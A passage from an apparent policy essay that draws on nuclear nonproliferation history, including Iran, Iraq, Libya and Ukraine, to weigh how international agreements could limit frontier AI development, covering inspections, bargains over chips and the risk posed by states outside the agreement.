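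Iran could repair much of the damage from attacks on its nuclear programme. Stuxnet, a computer program that the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Before the strikes, Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Afterwards it suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer confirm where the uranium was. By the end of February 2026, Iran was at war with Israel and the United States again.

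Force delayed the programmes in all three countries, but in Iraq it strengthened the government's determination, and in Iran it left outsiders knowing much less about the programme. Outsiders also lost access in Iraq in December 1998, when the UN withdrew its inspectors just before four days of American and British bombing. The inspectors did not return for almost four years. Attackers who rely on inspectors to find a programme may therefore lose their best source of information if they bomb it.

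Bombing a data centre would set back the training of a new model, especially if export controls made the chips hard to replace. It would do much less against a finished model, because the state could store copies elsewhere before the attack. The state would also have good reason to rebuild in small clusters hidden among ordinary buildings.

### Offering something in return for limits

Offering access to technology can give a government a reason to let inspectors stay. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while exports to non-members would be refused by default. Similarly, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons get access to civilian nuclear technology and open their facilities to inspectors in return.

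Sharing technology can backfire. In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that civilian nuclear aid made countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons, particularly if they faced a security threat. An AI provider can reduce this risk by letting a country use a model remotely, without handing over chips or weights, and cutting off access if the country cheats. But this ability to cut off access makes the offer less valuable to a government that does not trust the provider to keep its word.

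Security guarantees worked for some American partners. South Korea and Taiwan both pursued nuclear weapons in the 1970s and stopped under American pressure. They depended on the United States for protection, so Washington could promise to maintain it and threaten to withdraw it. An American promise means much less to a government that considers the United States its main enemy.

Written assurances can also be weak. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up about 1,900 strategic warheads left over from the Soviet Union, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine gave up less than a working arsenal of that size. Russia broke its promise when it invaded in 2014, and the agreement did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine.

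Libya is the case isolated rulers are most likely to remember. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Libya had bought centrifuges and a bomb design from a Pakistani smuggling network but was far from making a bomb. Sanctions had hurt its economy for years, the United States had just invaded Iraq, and Western officials had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts. In *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock argue that this pressure worked partly because Washington made clear that it wanted Gaddafi to change his policy and would not insist on removing him.

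Libya let the Americans fly its most sensitive nuclear equipment to Tennessee, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions. In 2011 NATO countries bombed Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, under a UN mandate to protect civilians, and rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry said the nuclear deal had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it. The deal did not cause the uprising, and an unfinished weapons programme might not have saved Gaddafi. But a ruler deciding whether to disarm could reasonably see that the promise had lasted less than eight years. Gaddafi had not fully kept his side of the deal either, since the new government found chemical weapons he had never declared.

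The collapse of the North Korean and Iranian deals and Libya's experience are both reasons to exchange concessions in small steps. A bargain over AI should also focus more on chips than on models. A state that hands over its chips no longer has them, as with the centrifuges Libya sent to Tennessee, but it can secretly keep a copy of a model.

### Whether an outsider is a reason to abandon the rules

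Even if none of these responses works, the leading states may still gain from restraining themselves, because the danger from an outsider adds to the danger from their own race. Roussel and colleagues assumed that a race carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If an outsider adds a separate risk of 3 per cent whatever the leaders do, the total is about 18 per cent if the leaders race and 3 per cent if they restrain themselves. The case for restraint is weaker if the outsider is almost certain to cause the same disaster soon. Restraint then only delays the disaster, unless the leaders use the extra time to stop the outsider or to prepare.

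Some rules are worth keeping whatever states outside them do. If North Korea let software launch its nuclear missiles, the United States and China would be no safer for doing the same. A rule that an officer must approve drone strikes is harder to keep, because an army that waits for approval might lose to one that does not. Nuclear powers with much larger forces than North Korea could probably accept that disadvantage, but a small neighbour might not.

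Weapons treaties show the same difference. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's exit, and South Korea and Japan stayed non-nuclear under American protection. Five of Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty because they feared an invasion by Russia, which had never joined. An outsider is therefore most likely to break up an agreement by threatening members that have no other protection, and stronger members can help preserve the agreement by defending them.

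How long the leaders can limit development depends on how soon an outsider would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if America and China paused together, the next developer would take a couple of years. The leaders could not safely use all of that time, because they would need some of it to notice that an outsider was catching up and to restart their own work. If each step took three months, a six-month lead would leave no time to pause, while a 24-month lead would leave 18 months.

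Even a two-year lead may be too short for the most cautious plans. In Gan's model, racing companies complete the transition to AI that outperforms experts in 18 months, while companies under a common rule take 69. An outsider two years behind the racing companies would finish in 42 months, 27 months before the companies under the common rule. Export controls and other barriers would have to cut the outsider's speed by about 40 per cent to keep it behind those companies.

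An agreement may work without an isolated state that depends on models published by others. If the leading American and Chinese companies slowed down and stopped publishing their best models, North Korea would slow down too. China has its own chips, researchers and data centres, so an agreement without it would give the United States much less time.
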